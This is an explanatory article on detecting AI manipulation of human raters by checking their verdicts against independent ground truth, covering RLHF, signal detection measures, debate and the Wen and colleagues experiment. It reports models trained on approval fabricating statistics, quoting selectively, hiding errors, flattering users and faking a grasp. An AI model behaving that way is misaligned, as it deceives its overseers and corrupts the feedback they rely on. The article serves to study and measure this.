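# Measuring Manipulation of Human Raters by Comparing Their Ratings with Independent Ground Truth

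## What is compared, and what counts as a sign of manipulation

Comparing human ratings with independent ground truth tests whether an AI system gets good ratings because its answers are correct or because they convince the raters. Developers train and rank AI systems partly on which answers people prefer or believe. Raters usually approve correct answers and reject wrong ones, but when a wrong answer convinces them, the system gets the same reward as for a correct one. To find out how often this happens, researchers give raters tasks whose answers the researchers already know from a source independent of both the AI and the raters, called the *ground truth*. They then measure how well the raters' verdicts match the ground truth, and whether the match gets worse when the AI changes.

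### Why developers use approval, and what approval rewards

Nobody can write a formula that scores the answers to most of what people ask a chatbot, so people rate the answers instead. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain that this is practical because people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots using non-experts' choices between pairs of short clips, without giving the programs access to the score.

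The method that grew out of this work, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), runs in three stages. Developers fine-tune a language model on good example answers. They then show raters several answers to the same prompt, record which ones the raters prefer, and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those preferences. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the usual assumption is that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

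P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

so that equal scores mean a coin flip and a lead of 2 points means a preference about 88% of the time. Finally, developers adjust the language model until its answers score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. Without that penalty, as Liu and colleagues explain, the model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. In commercial practice the cycle repeats, with new preference data and new reward models, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Most providers still depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they use it, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026).

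Correctness appears nowhere in the formula. It affects the score only so far as raters notice it.

Approval is also used to test finished systems. On the website Arena, visitors see two anonymous answers side by side and vote for the better one. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that Arena had collected more than 10 million such votes and had annualised revenue of 100 million dollars from selling evaluations to AI labs and other companies. The Chinese outlet IT之家 cautions in its weekly report on the ranking, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), that the votes reflect users' subjective preferences and not tested ability.

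A test can miss the effects of training when it uses the same kind of signal that trained the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training reward. The small group of users who tried the new version before launch seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it based on the users' response, found that it flattered people and validated their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it within days. The company initially attributed this behaviour to several changes combined, and thought the click data had probably amplified it because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

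Flattery is fairly easy to see afterwards. Faults that the rater cannot see at all are harder to detect, and one appeared at the very start of RLHF. *Learning from human preferences*, OpenAI's post about the 2017 work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers addressed this by adding visual cues to the scene.

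*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem about this kind of failure. Its example is an assistant that installs software and can send error messages to a place where the user never sees them. A user who sees no error message cannot tell whether the installation succeeded or the assistant hid the error. If the user tends to assume success, hiding errors earns better feedback than showing them, and training reinforces the hiding. In general, when raters see only part of what happened, RLHF maximises how good the work looks to them, G_obs, rather than how good it is, G. The paper defines the overestimation error as the larger of 0 and G_obs − G. It proves that if RLHF then settles on behaviour that is not the best available, that behaviour either inflates its apparent success ("deceptive inflation"), or does worse work to make a good impression, or both.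 G_obs and G would be equal for a rater who knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly from that, because such a rater would account for the possibility of hidden errors, but real raters do not have that knowledge.

### The basic experiment

A theorem of this kind shows that an incentive exists, but it takes an experiment to find out whether outputs actually mislead raters. An experimenter collects tasks and an answer key. Two versions of an AI, usually the same model before and after a round of training, attempt the tasks. Raters see each task and output, but not the key, and accept or reject the output. The experimenter then checks both the outputs and the raters' verdicts against the key to see whether the acceptance rate rose more than the rate of correct outputs.

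Whether the comparison is meaningful depends on several details of the experiment. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that raters accepted more wrong answers after RLHF. They did not tell raters which version of the model had produced an output, and they let no rater see the same question twice, since a rater might judge it more accurately the second time. They also calculated the rate of wrongly accepted errors only on questions that both versions got wrong. Without this restriction, the rate could rise because training had fixed the easy mistakes. Raters would miss a larger share of the hard ones that remained, even though no single output had become more persuasive.

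The rater need not be human. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using only a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward and the answer key only for measurement. In the plain version of this training, the reward kept rising while the accuracy of the answers peaked early and then fell. Because the weaker model stayed frozen throughout, any decline in the accuracy of its verdicts came from the outputs and not from fatigue, boredom or growing trust. Experiments with people can never rule out these other causes quite as well, but outputs that fool a small language model may not fool a person.

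### Where the answer key comes from

Everything rests on the key, and each kind of key has its own way of being wrong.

In some experiments, the AI can read a text that the rater cannot see. The correct answer is determined by the text, so the rater must rely on what the AI reports about it. Wen and colleagues got a similar effect by showing raters a passage of about 5,000 tokens but giving them only three minutes to decide. However, a text can support more than one reading, and an answer key based on a text records what is written there, which may not be true.

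Someone must still decide what the text implies. For the reading questions that Wen and colleagues used, three to five people had done this without a time limit. Where no mechanical check exists, the usual standard is consensus among careful readers or experts. This makes possible a design called sandwiching, which tests non-experts on tasks that experts can mark. But if an argument misleads the markers in the same way as the raters, the answer key will match the ratings and the comparison won't reveal the error.

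Unit tests, small programs that run a piece of code on chosen inputs and check the result, grade code automatically, but people still design them. The programming problems in the same experiment had an average of 34 tests each. A program can pass all of them and still fail on an untested input, and a faulty test can reject a correct program. The raters wrote three to five tests per program, and some incorrect programs passed all of those. Using more tests makes this less common but doesn't rule it out.

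Machine-checked proof is the strictest ground truth available. A proof checker verifies that each step follows from the axioms, but it would also accept a valid proof of a slightly different theorem, so the formal statement may not match the question the rater judged. Experiments in mathematics often use a less strict test and compare only the final answer with a reference answer, as Kenton and colleagues did. An output that reaches the right number through a flawed argument then counts as correct, and a rater who rejects it for that flaw counts as mistaken.

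For forecasts and advice, the ground truth may be what happened later. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets on people who received AI recommendations. In one of them, laypeople predicted whether offenders would be rearrested, and the AI adviser was a statistical model of rearrest within three years of release. Rearrest depends on where the police look as well as on what people do. Outcomes are also noisy. An event correctly given a 70% probability still fails to happen three times in ten, so a single outcome is weak evidence about the quality of a single forecast. Advice can also change the outcome used to test it. If a court keeps someone in prison because of a predicted rearrest, no one can observe whether that person would have been rearrested after release.

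### The measures, with a worked example

With a key in hand, four quantities follow from counting:

- Approval rate = accepted outputs ÷ all outputs
- True positive rate (TPR) = accepted correct outputs ÷ all correct outputs
- False positive rate (FPR) = accepted incorrect outputs ÷ all incorrect outputs
- Approval-correctness gap = approval rate − share of outputs that are correct

If p is the share of outputs that are correct, two identities connect them:

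approval rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

gap = (1 − p) × FPR − p × (1 − TPR)

The gap is wrongly accepted outputs minus wrongly rejected ones. It can be zero even when raters make many mistakes of both kinds, so it should not be interpreted on its own.

In an invented example, a model produces 100 outputs before training and 100 after, and 50 of each set are correct. Raters accept 40 correct and 15 incorrect outputs from the first set, and 46 correct and 30 incorrect outputs from the second.

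| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs correct | 50% | 50% |
| Approval rate | 55% | 76% |
| Approval-correctness gap | 5 points | 26 points |
| True positive rate | 80% | 92% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 60% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.37 | 1.15 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.16 | −0.83 |

The model had not improved at all, but a developer who saw only the approval rate would conclude that it had improved a great deal. Of the 21 extra approvals, 15 went to wrong outputs. To gain 15 approvals through more correct answers, at the raters' original rates, the model would have had to correct 30 of its 50 wrong answers, because each correction raises the chance of approval only from 30% to 80%.

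The last two rows of the table come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study the limits of the senses. As *Beyond detection rate*, a primer on its use in attention research, sets out, the theory treats a yes-or-no judgment as a reading on a scale of evidence. Here the reading is how correct an output looks. Correct outputs give higher readings on average than incorrect ones, but the two spreads overlap, and the rater accepts everything above some cut-off. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the two averages. The *threshold* is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. The standard estimates, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies to a language model's decisions to act, are

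d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −½ × [z(TPR) + z(FPR)]

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the centre of a normal curve, in standard deviations. The estimates assume that both spreads are normal and equally wide. A rater who cannot tell right from wrong has a d′ of 0. A positive c means a strict rater and a negative c a lenient one.

Before training, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.30) is −0.52, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 1.37 and a threshold (c) of −0.16. After training, z(0.92) is 1.41 and z(0.60) is 0.25, which gives a d′ of 1.15 and a c of −0.83. So the raters became slightly worse at telling correct from incorrect outputs and much more willing to approve both. The threshold shift explains most of the rise in the false positive rate from 30% to 60%. The rate would have risen to about 34% if only sensitivity had changed, and to about 56% if only the threshold had.

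A sample this small supports the finding that the threshold shifted, but not the finding that d′ changed. With 50 outputs of each kind and independent verdicts, the shift in threshold is about three times its standard error, while the standard error on the change in d′ is about 0.42, roughly twice the change itself. Small samples also produce rates of exactly 0 or 1, for which z is infinite. The usual correction is to add one half to the count of acceptances and one to the number of outputs before dividing. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends this correction for tests of how well people check AI work.

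Random mistakes in the key are a fairly small problem. If the key mislabelled a tenth of the correct outputs and a tenth of the incorrect ones, the false positive rate in the example would appear to rise from 35% to 63% instead of from 30% to 60%. A key that contains the same mistakes the raters make is far worse, because it can hide the rise altogether.

Other summary measures combine the raters' ability to discriminate with their threshold, which signal detection separates. Kenton and colleagues track the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and uses all four counts of right and wrong verdicts, and they define reward hacking as a fall in it. In the worked example it drops from 0.50 to 0.37. The shift in threshold alone would have lowered it to 0.43, so more than half of the fall is unrelated to the raters' ability to discriminate. The coefficient may therefore be enough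 for a developer who cares only whether the verdicts still track the truth, but not for anyone who wants to know why they stopped tracking it.

A lenient threshold is not always a fault, and a high false positive rate can result from sensible trust in a good system. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes over-reliance as a threshold too lenient *for the stakes*, and the best threshold also depends on how often the AI is right. When half the outputs are wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best c is 0, and the raters in the example moved away from it. If 90% of the outputs had been correct, a rater with a d′ of 1.37 who wanted to maximize correct verdicts should have set c near −1.6, and would have accepted about 82% of the incorrect outputs.

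### Error, deference and manipulation

The figures in the table could come about in quite different ways, and only one of them deserves the name of manipulation.

A rater may approve a wrong answer because the AI's best attempt contains a subtle mistake, even if training never favoured persuasive mistakes. A gap between approval and correctness, measured once on one version of one model, is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond fallible raters. Comparing the model before and after training gives stronger evidence, especially on questions that both versions get wrong. Even then, the two versions may make different mistakes on the same question, and the trained version's mistake may be subtler by chance.

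Ratings may also be wrong because the rater skims, tires, or assumes that the AI is right. Experimenters can check for carelessness by recording how long raters spend and how many tests they run, as Wen and colleagues did. Deference is harder to identify, and it is less widespread than the worry about it suggests. Across ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, Berger and colleagues found that people who disagreed with a correct AI recommendation switched to it only 34% of the time, and that they rejected incorrect ones 80% of the time. In the formulas above, acceptance rates of 34% for correct recommendations and 20% for incorrect ones give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, which means that people discriminated poorly and were too reluctant to switch. But these people had formed their own view, and a rater who reads a long answer on an unfamiliar subject may behave quite differently.

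Raters' own state can also change, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) presents a view in which these changes help to produce the labels. The standard view treats disagreement between raters as noise around a stable preference, which averages out with enough labels. But if many raters change in the same way, more labels only make the wrong answer look more certain.

A lower c can mean either that the raters relaxed their standard or that the outputs became more convincing, so the large change in c does not prove deference, and the small change in d′ may not be the AI's whole effect. If every output, right or wrong, looks more convincing by the same amount while the raters keep the same standard, both distributions move up the scale, the cut-off stays put, and the formulas give the same lower c as if the raters had relaxed. The study design can separate the two explanations.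 If the same raters judge both versions in mixed order without knowing which is which, they have no reason to trust one version more, so a shift in c must come from something in the outputs. If one group rated the old model in spring and another rated the new one in autumn, either explanation is possible.

Even if a model's outputs led raters to accept errors, they may have done so by fair means. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that the listener can examine, from manipulation, which gets around the listener's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. They treat deception, the deliberate creation of false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation. In experiments with 10,101 participants, they counted manipulative cues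 in a model's messages separately from changes in what people believed and did, because both good and bad arguments can change minds. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how far it succeeded in changing beliefs and behavior. So neither measurement can replace the other, and a count of accepted errors does not show why raters accepted them.

Some definitions of manipulation require more than a misleading effect. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) proposes four axes, which are whether the system has an incentive to change people, whether it acts with intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. RLHF creates the incentive by construction, and a rise in wrongly accepted answers is a modest harm. Intent is harder to establish. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses a deliberately minimal definition, under which a system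 has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition is meant to separate a systematic pattern from influence by chance. Ratings can establish that pattern, but they can't show whether the system planned it.

Experiments with an answer key can use a narrower definition of manipulation, as influence that works by misleading. An output manipulates raters in this sense when it gets them to accept a wrong answer through features that give no good reason to believe it, such as an invented statistic, a quotation that omits an inconvenient sentence, or code so tangled that the rater gives up reading it. This definition requires no assumptions about the system's intent, but someone has to read the outputs, because an honest mistake with a plausible argument and an answer with a fabricated source can both be recorded as wrong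 answers that raters accepted.

Some signs appear only when researchers ask raters for more than a single accept-or-reject verdict. If raters lower a rating after learning what the output led to, this suggests that their original approval was based on appearances. Raters can also become more confident without becoming more accurate, which is called confidence drift, even while their verdicts stay the same. Raters who start with different views may converge after hearing from the AI on an answer that is wrong according to the answer key.

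## Four readings of a gap between approval and correctness

After training in the worked example, the raters' approval rate was 26 percentage points higher than the share of the model's outputs that were correct. Some researchers would blame the training, because rewarding a model for approval teaches it to mislead. Others would ask whether the model had the information it needed to be right, and whether the raters had judged the outputs or just trusted the system. Researchers who study debate would point out that no rival had challenged the model's outputs. Some would reply that accuracy, however well measured, leaves out much of what makes influence manipulative.

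### Training on approval teaches models to mislead

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. R\* is what developers actually want, such as correct answers, and establishing it usually takes experts with unlimited time. R_human is the verdict of an ordinary rater with a few minutes. R_train is the substitute for that verdict used in training, typically a reward model. Training increases R_train, but because the reward model was trained on human judgments, it shares people's weaknesses, and an output that exploits it may fool people too. If raters are persuaded by confident rhetoric, the reward model scores rhetoric highly, the language model produces more of it, and R_human rises while R\* does not change. They call this "unintended sophistry" because nobody asked for it. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once it is the target.

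A model that exploits only the reward model does less damage than one that also fools people. An unreadable summary may get a high automatic score, but anyone who reads it will reject it. Developers usually catch a failed training run by reading a few outputs, and outputs that fool people can fool the developers too. On this view, the approval-correctness gap is the right thing to measure, since it grows whenever R_human rises faster than R\*.

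Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give a reason that applies even to careful raters. Advice is worth whatever comes of following it, and a rater who scores a conversation as it ends has to predict that. In simplified form, the rating reflects a *foresight value*:

foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s), summed over possible states of the world s

Here U(s) is how well things turn out for the user if s is the true state, and b(s) is the probability that the rater assigns to s after the conversation. Because the AI's words helped to form b, the AI can earn a higher rating either by giving better advice or by making the rater too optimistic, which Liang and colleagues call "positive illusion". For example, if a shopping assistant says a television has a feature it lacks, the customer will be pleased until the television arrives without that feature.

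Their remedy is the *hindsight rating*, which raters give after seeing the actual or simulated consequences of the advice. The AI still influences what the user chooses, but no longer what the rater believes about those consequences. The simulation may be wrong, but as long as its errors don't depend on what the AI told the user, the AI gains nothing by making the consequences sound better than they are.

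Neither argument shows that training on approval always has this effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the condition under which it makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. In the standard version of RLHF, with its penalty for straying from the starting model, the ideal result of training is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

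where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the training pushes. On a given question, agreement with the false belief becomes more common exactly when the agreeing answers have a higher average e^(βr) than the correcting ones.

In an invented case, a model agrees with a false belief in 20% of its answers and β is 1. If agreeing answers score one point more than corrections, training raises that share to about 40%, while a starting share of 1% would rise to less than 3%. If they score one point less, the 20% share falls to about 8%. Training thus amplifies a bias that is already in the reward, and in RLHF that bias comes from the raters. The same mathematics covers any other behaviour that someone can score, including persuasive errors. Under strong training, a few rare answers with extremely high rewards may also come to dominate the average, which can produce surprising results.

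### Missing information and deference explain much of the gap

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, agree that optimising for human feedback clearly creates incentives to mislead people, and that this has already happened in production systems trained on feedback from users. But they doubt that the experiment by Wen and colleagues shows how strong the effect is in standard RLHF, which relies on annotators. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o episode fits this distinction fairly well. The company believed that its changes, including the new reward for users' clicks, had together weakened a primary reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. It did not say whether that signal came from annotators.

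They object that neither model was given the whole story. In the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. The model in training received stories cut so short that most no longer contained the answer. A model that can't find out which answer is right can only learn to earn reward by sounding right. In Shapira and colleagues' terms, the reward could hardly favour correct answers, so training had little to amplify except plausibility. Chandna and colleagues consider these bugs that any developer would want to fix, and they expect that a model with the whole story would have far more to gain from telling the truth.

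Wen and co-authors replied in the same post that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because real raters can't check a long text in a few minutes either. They added that cutting texts short is common in popular training software, and that companies without a leading lab's budget may still do it. They also said they had neither prompted the model to deceive nor rewarded deception as such. Their defence seems stronger for the reward model than for the model being trained. A hurried rater resembles a reward model without the story, but a developer who wants a model to answer questions about a text would normally let it read the text.

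Raters can also cause a gap. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people who check an AI's work often answer the questions they know and defer to the AI on the rest. This can look like successful oversight. For example, if a rater knows 40% of the answers to a set of two-option questions and guesses the rest, the rater alone scores 70%. If the rater instead defers to a model that is right 75% of the time, the joint score rises to 85%, higher than either scores alone. But the rater has accepted every error on the questions they don't know. The approval-correctness gap is 15 points, and it would be the same if the model had given no arguments. As the questions get harder, the share that the rater knows shrinks towards zero, and so does the value of the check.

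Two biases make deference likely. Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and neglect evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Recchia and colleagues worry that knowing a system is usually right may be enough to trigger both. Experiments in which the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time can miss this effect, because raters who trusted it blindly would be wrong half the time.

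Raters who can't tell which version of a model they are judging have no reason to defer more to one version, so the objection about deference applies mostly to single measurements. The objection about missing information also applies to comparisons of a model before and after training.

### Persuasion favours the truth when a rival can answer

In all of these cases, a single system speaks to the rater. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding a second one. The two systems each give an answer and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each system is rewarded only for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

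One of their examples shows why this might be so. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the judge has no way of counting them. If her total is false, her figure for the lower or upper half of the range must be false too. Bob points to the false half, Alice splits it in two, and Bob again points to the false part. After about twenty steps they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Bob needs to find only one flaw in the set of claims that Alice has to keep consistent.

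Irving and colleagues describe this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They consider a judge limited to polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This judge can check a single system's answers to problems in the class NP. With two ideal debaters, the same judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, which includes everything solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the solution takes. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, and few everyday disputes can be divided into parts as neatly as a count of primes.

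If the claim holds, persuasiveness is not dangerous in itself. The debaters choose what to argue and may agree, so neither has to defend a falsehood. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) points out that ideal debaters would never lie under the original rule, which has judges vote against any debater caught in a lie. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, measure a speaker's persuasiveness by how often judges choose its answer, which requires no answer key. They argue that when two speakers oppose each other, greater persuasiveness helps judges find the truth because it helps the speaker with the true answer more. They expect it to hinder judges who hear only a lone adviser, who may be arguing for either answer. Developers could then keep optimising for approval even where nobody knows the right answer, as long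 as an equally capable rival also speaks.

Irving and colleagues call their central claim empirical and list several ways it could fail. Judges who already hold a false belief may assess arguments by whether they like the conclusion. A debate may turn on concepts that the judge doesn't understand. Some conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence, whereas a debate follows a single line of argument. They would accept a debate that ends in an honest admission of ignorance, but they warn that successful lies could be disastrous. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* names obfuscated arguments as another possible obstacle. If a flawed argument is so tangled that the rival can't locate the flaw, the rival's failure to refute it doesn't show that the argument is sound.

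### Accuracy leaves out how influence works

In a 2026 Google DeepMind evaluation, Akbulut and colleagues separate two kinds of harm. Manipulation does *process harm* even when it fails, because it undermines a person's ability to reason and decide. It does *outcome harm* only if the person changes a belief or behaviour against their own interests. An answer key measures neither. Suppose a chatbot invents a deadline to frighten a user into taking a medicine that works. The user now holds a true belief, so a test of accuracy would count the conversation as a success.

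They therefore count manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency, and separately measure what people go on to believe and do. Before release, a developer can observe a model's tactics much more reliably than their eventual consequences.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, raise a similar problem for debate. Several honest arguments may lead to the correct verdict, so a debater can choose among them for another purpose. In their model, a debater picks a strategy that keeps its chance of winning above some threshold γ and also serves a hidden objective. In a debate about whether a bridge is safe, for example, a debater could make only true statements and win with the right answer, so that the approval-correctness gap is zero, and still dwell on one contractor's past failures until the judge would never hire that firm.

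Their mathematical example is narrower, because it measures how much the debate reveals about a hidden variable, not whether the judge comes to believe anything false. The debater shifts its estimates by amounts too small for the rival to challenge successfully, and the information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A rival that challenges only errors can't prevent this kind of steering, no matter how strong truth's advantage is.

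### Common ground and points of dispute

These views conflict less than they seem to. RLHF normally has one speaker per answer, and in that case Khan and colleagues share Wen and colleagues' concern that a more persuasive system makes raters less accurate. Hindsight ratings and debate both give the rater information that the system under evaluation doesn't control. The theorem by Lang and colleagues supports both sides of the argument about missing information. In their model, a system benefits from misleading raters because they can't see everything, so an experiment that hides more information from raters than they would miss in practice will exaggerate a real effect.

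The remaining disagreements concern matters that experiments can test, at least in part.

| Question | Observation favouring one side | Observation favouring the other |
|---|---|---|
| Does training on approval mislead raters even when the model and the reward model have the information they need? | Raters accept more wrong answers after training (Wen and colleagues) | Accuracy rises and raters accept no more wrong answers than before (Chandna and colleagues) |
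| Do immediate ratings reward illusions? | Ratings fall once raters learn the outcome, and fall furthest for models trained on immediate approval (Liang and colleagues) | Ratings fall equally for all models, which suggests that raters are just poor forecasters |
| Do raters respond to the output or to the system's reputation? | Acceptance of the same wrong output, and confidence in it, rise when raters hear that the system is reliable (Recchia and colleagues) | With reputation held constant, acceptance depends on how the output argues (Wen and colleagues) |
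| Does a majority of raters correct individual mistakes? | Raters err independently, so a vote helps, as Irving and colleagues hope | Raters share a weakness and agree on the same wrong answers |
| Does a rival make persuasion safe? | Judges become more accurate as both speakers become more persuasive (Khan and colleagues) | Accuracy stalls or falls, especially where judges start with a false belief |
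| Is influence harmless if the verdict is correct? | People's later choices are equally good whatever tactics the system used | Pressure or selective truth leads to worse choices despite correct verdicts (Akbulut and colleagues; Holland and colleagues) |

Wen and co-authors regard missing information as a realistic feature of human rating, which complicates the first question. A test that gives raters everything they need would show what approval training does under good conditions, but not what it does to hurried raters. To learn that, experimenters would have to vary how much time and information raters get, and find out where actual annotators fall in that range.

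No experiment can fully settle the last question. Akbulut and colleagues hold that bypassing someone's reasoning is a harm in itself, which is a moral claim. Experiments can test whether manipulative tactics lead to bad choices, but someone who objects to the tactics themselves would still object if the choices were good.

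## Does training on approval make raters miss more errors?

After RLHF, the raters in the experiment by Wen and colleagues approved more wrong outputs on every task and under every reward, raising their false positive rate by 18 to 24 percentage points. The cause is disputed because the training withheld information that a developer would normally provide. A 2026 experiment that withheld nothing found a similar decline, but its judge was an AI model.

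### How Wen and colleagues ran the experiment

The study used two tasks that a computer could score for correctness. This score is the reward R\*. In the reading task, each question came with a passage and two answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick an answer and argue for it. In the programming task, the model had to solve an algorithmic problem in Python, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

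Wen and colleagues used two small models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. For the reading task, they tried two versions of the training reward R_train. One used a reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about this kind of question. The other used a reward model trained on general preferences, taken from 38,716 votes on Arena.

No large collection of human verdicts existed for programming, so the researchers watched how raters worked in a pilot study. The raters mostly relied on a few simple tests, averaging 2.4 per program. The researchers therefore set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests in the set, and 0 otherwise. This reward imitated the raters well. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two raters and 0.49 between the full set of tests and the raters' verdicts.

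The human ratings, R_human, came from 35 freelancers for the reading task and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering for the programming task. Readers had 3 minutes per question with the passage in front of them, while programmers had 10 minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Wen and colleagues first hired 45 readers and 20 programmers, then dropped the careless ones after a practice round, including readers who agreed blindly with the model. The remaining raters were probably less deferential than typical annotators. They gave their confidence on a five-point scale, and only ratings above 50% counted as approval, so "not sure" counted as a rejection.

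Each version of the model answered 250 sampled questions per dataset. On 200 of these, the two versions were either both right or both wrong, in equal numbers. Only one version was right on the other 50. Wen and colleagues reweighted the verdicts to restore the natural proportions. They calculated the false positive rate only on the roughly 100 questions that both versions got wrong. This comparison is unusually clean in the reading task because each question has only two options. Both versions must have picked the same wrong answer, so raters saw different arguments for it but no difference in the answer itself.

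### What changed after training

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. With the Arena reward it fell by 1.8 points, so a developer who relied on these raters would have thought the model had clearly improved when it had become slightly worse. If each of the roughly 100 questions received one independent verdict, the rise in the false positive rate is too large to attribute to chance, at about 3.5 times its standard error in both reading setups and 2.7 times in programming.

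To check whether a few gullible raters had produced the result, Wen and colleagues compared each rater's error rate on the two versions. The error rate rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward (p = 0.003), 76% with the Arena reward (p = 0.003) and 90% in programming (p = 0.049). The programming result is the weakest because it comes from only ten raters.

The raters did not put in less effort after the model was trained, either. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

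To test whether any reinforcement learning would have had this effect, whatever it rewarded, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness and had raters judge the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness went up this time, while approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose far less than under the approval-based rewards. This is good evidence that the reward matters, though it is stronger for programming than for reading. In the reading task, the correctness reward took no account of the argument, and the model's arguments were generally unconvincing. They left many raters unsure, and the experiment counted unsure raters as rejecting the answer. The smaller rise in false positives on that task may therefore reflect weak arguments, which would fool few people whatever the model was trained on.

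### Did raters lose sensitivity or lower their threshold?

The paper doesn't separate lost sensitivity from a more lenient threshold. Its four measures are correctness, approval, the error rate and the false positive rate, and the true positive rate is missing. But the first three are enough to work out which outputs received the extra approvals:

wrong and approved = (approval rate + error rate − share correct) ÷ 2

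correct and approved = (approval rate − error rate + share correct) ÷ 2

Wen and colleagues report that with the Arena reward, approval rose by 9.4 points, rater errors rose by 7.4 and correctness fell by 1.8. So as a share of all answers, wrong answers that raters approved rose by 9.3 points and correct answers that they approved rose by 0.1, which means nearly all the additional approvals went to wrong answers. If raters had only become more lenient, they would have approved more correct answers as well.

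The calculation for the other two setups assumes that correctness stayed the same. Under that assumption, approvals of wrong programs rose by about 14 points and approvals of correct programs did not change. With the task-specific reading reward, approvals of wrong answers rose by about 11 points and approvals of correct answers fell by about 5. A shift in the raters' threshold for approval can't explain this, since it would move both rates in the same direction. The raters' verdicts in this setup were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

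These figures also allow a rough estimate of sensitivity, d′, if we take the published false positive rate as the starting value and assume that about half of the reading answers and 35% of the programs were correct.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated d′ before training | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Estimated d′ after training | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
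| Fall, in standard errors | about 3.5 | about 1.6 | about 2.4 |

Other plausible starting values give almost the same falls. The standard errors are only approximate because they treat the 250 verdicts as a simple random sample, which they were not. The threshold also became more lenient, by about a quarter of a standard deviation with the Arena reward. So the raters probably lost sensitivity in all three setups, but the evidence is strong only for the task-specific reward. The sample includes about 100 questions that both versions got right, and the raters' acceptance rate on those would give a much more direct answer.

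### How the wrong outputs convinced people

To see how the models got errors accepted, Wen and colleagues also read the outputs and the raters' reasons. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. One question asked what would happen if money moved towards open-access journals, which are free to read. The starting model defended the wrong answer with vague remarks about publishers saving money. The trained model defended the same answer with what looked like quotations from economic studies, including authors, dates and dollar amounts. A rater agreed and cited the statistics as the reason.

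The trained model also contradicted itself less. The starting model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which raters noticed at once. The starting model's faulty reasoning about causes was also easier to spot. Some of the trained model's evidence was real but selective. When asked whether the Belphins, beings in one story, were robots or aliens, it supported the wrong answer with passages that a rater could find in the story.

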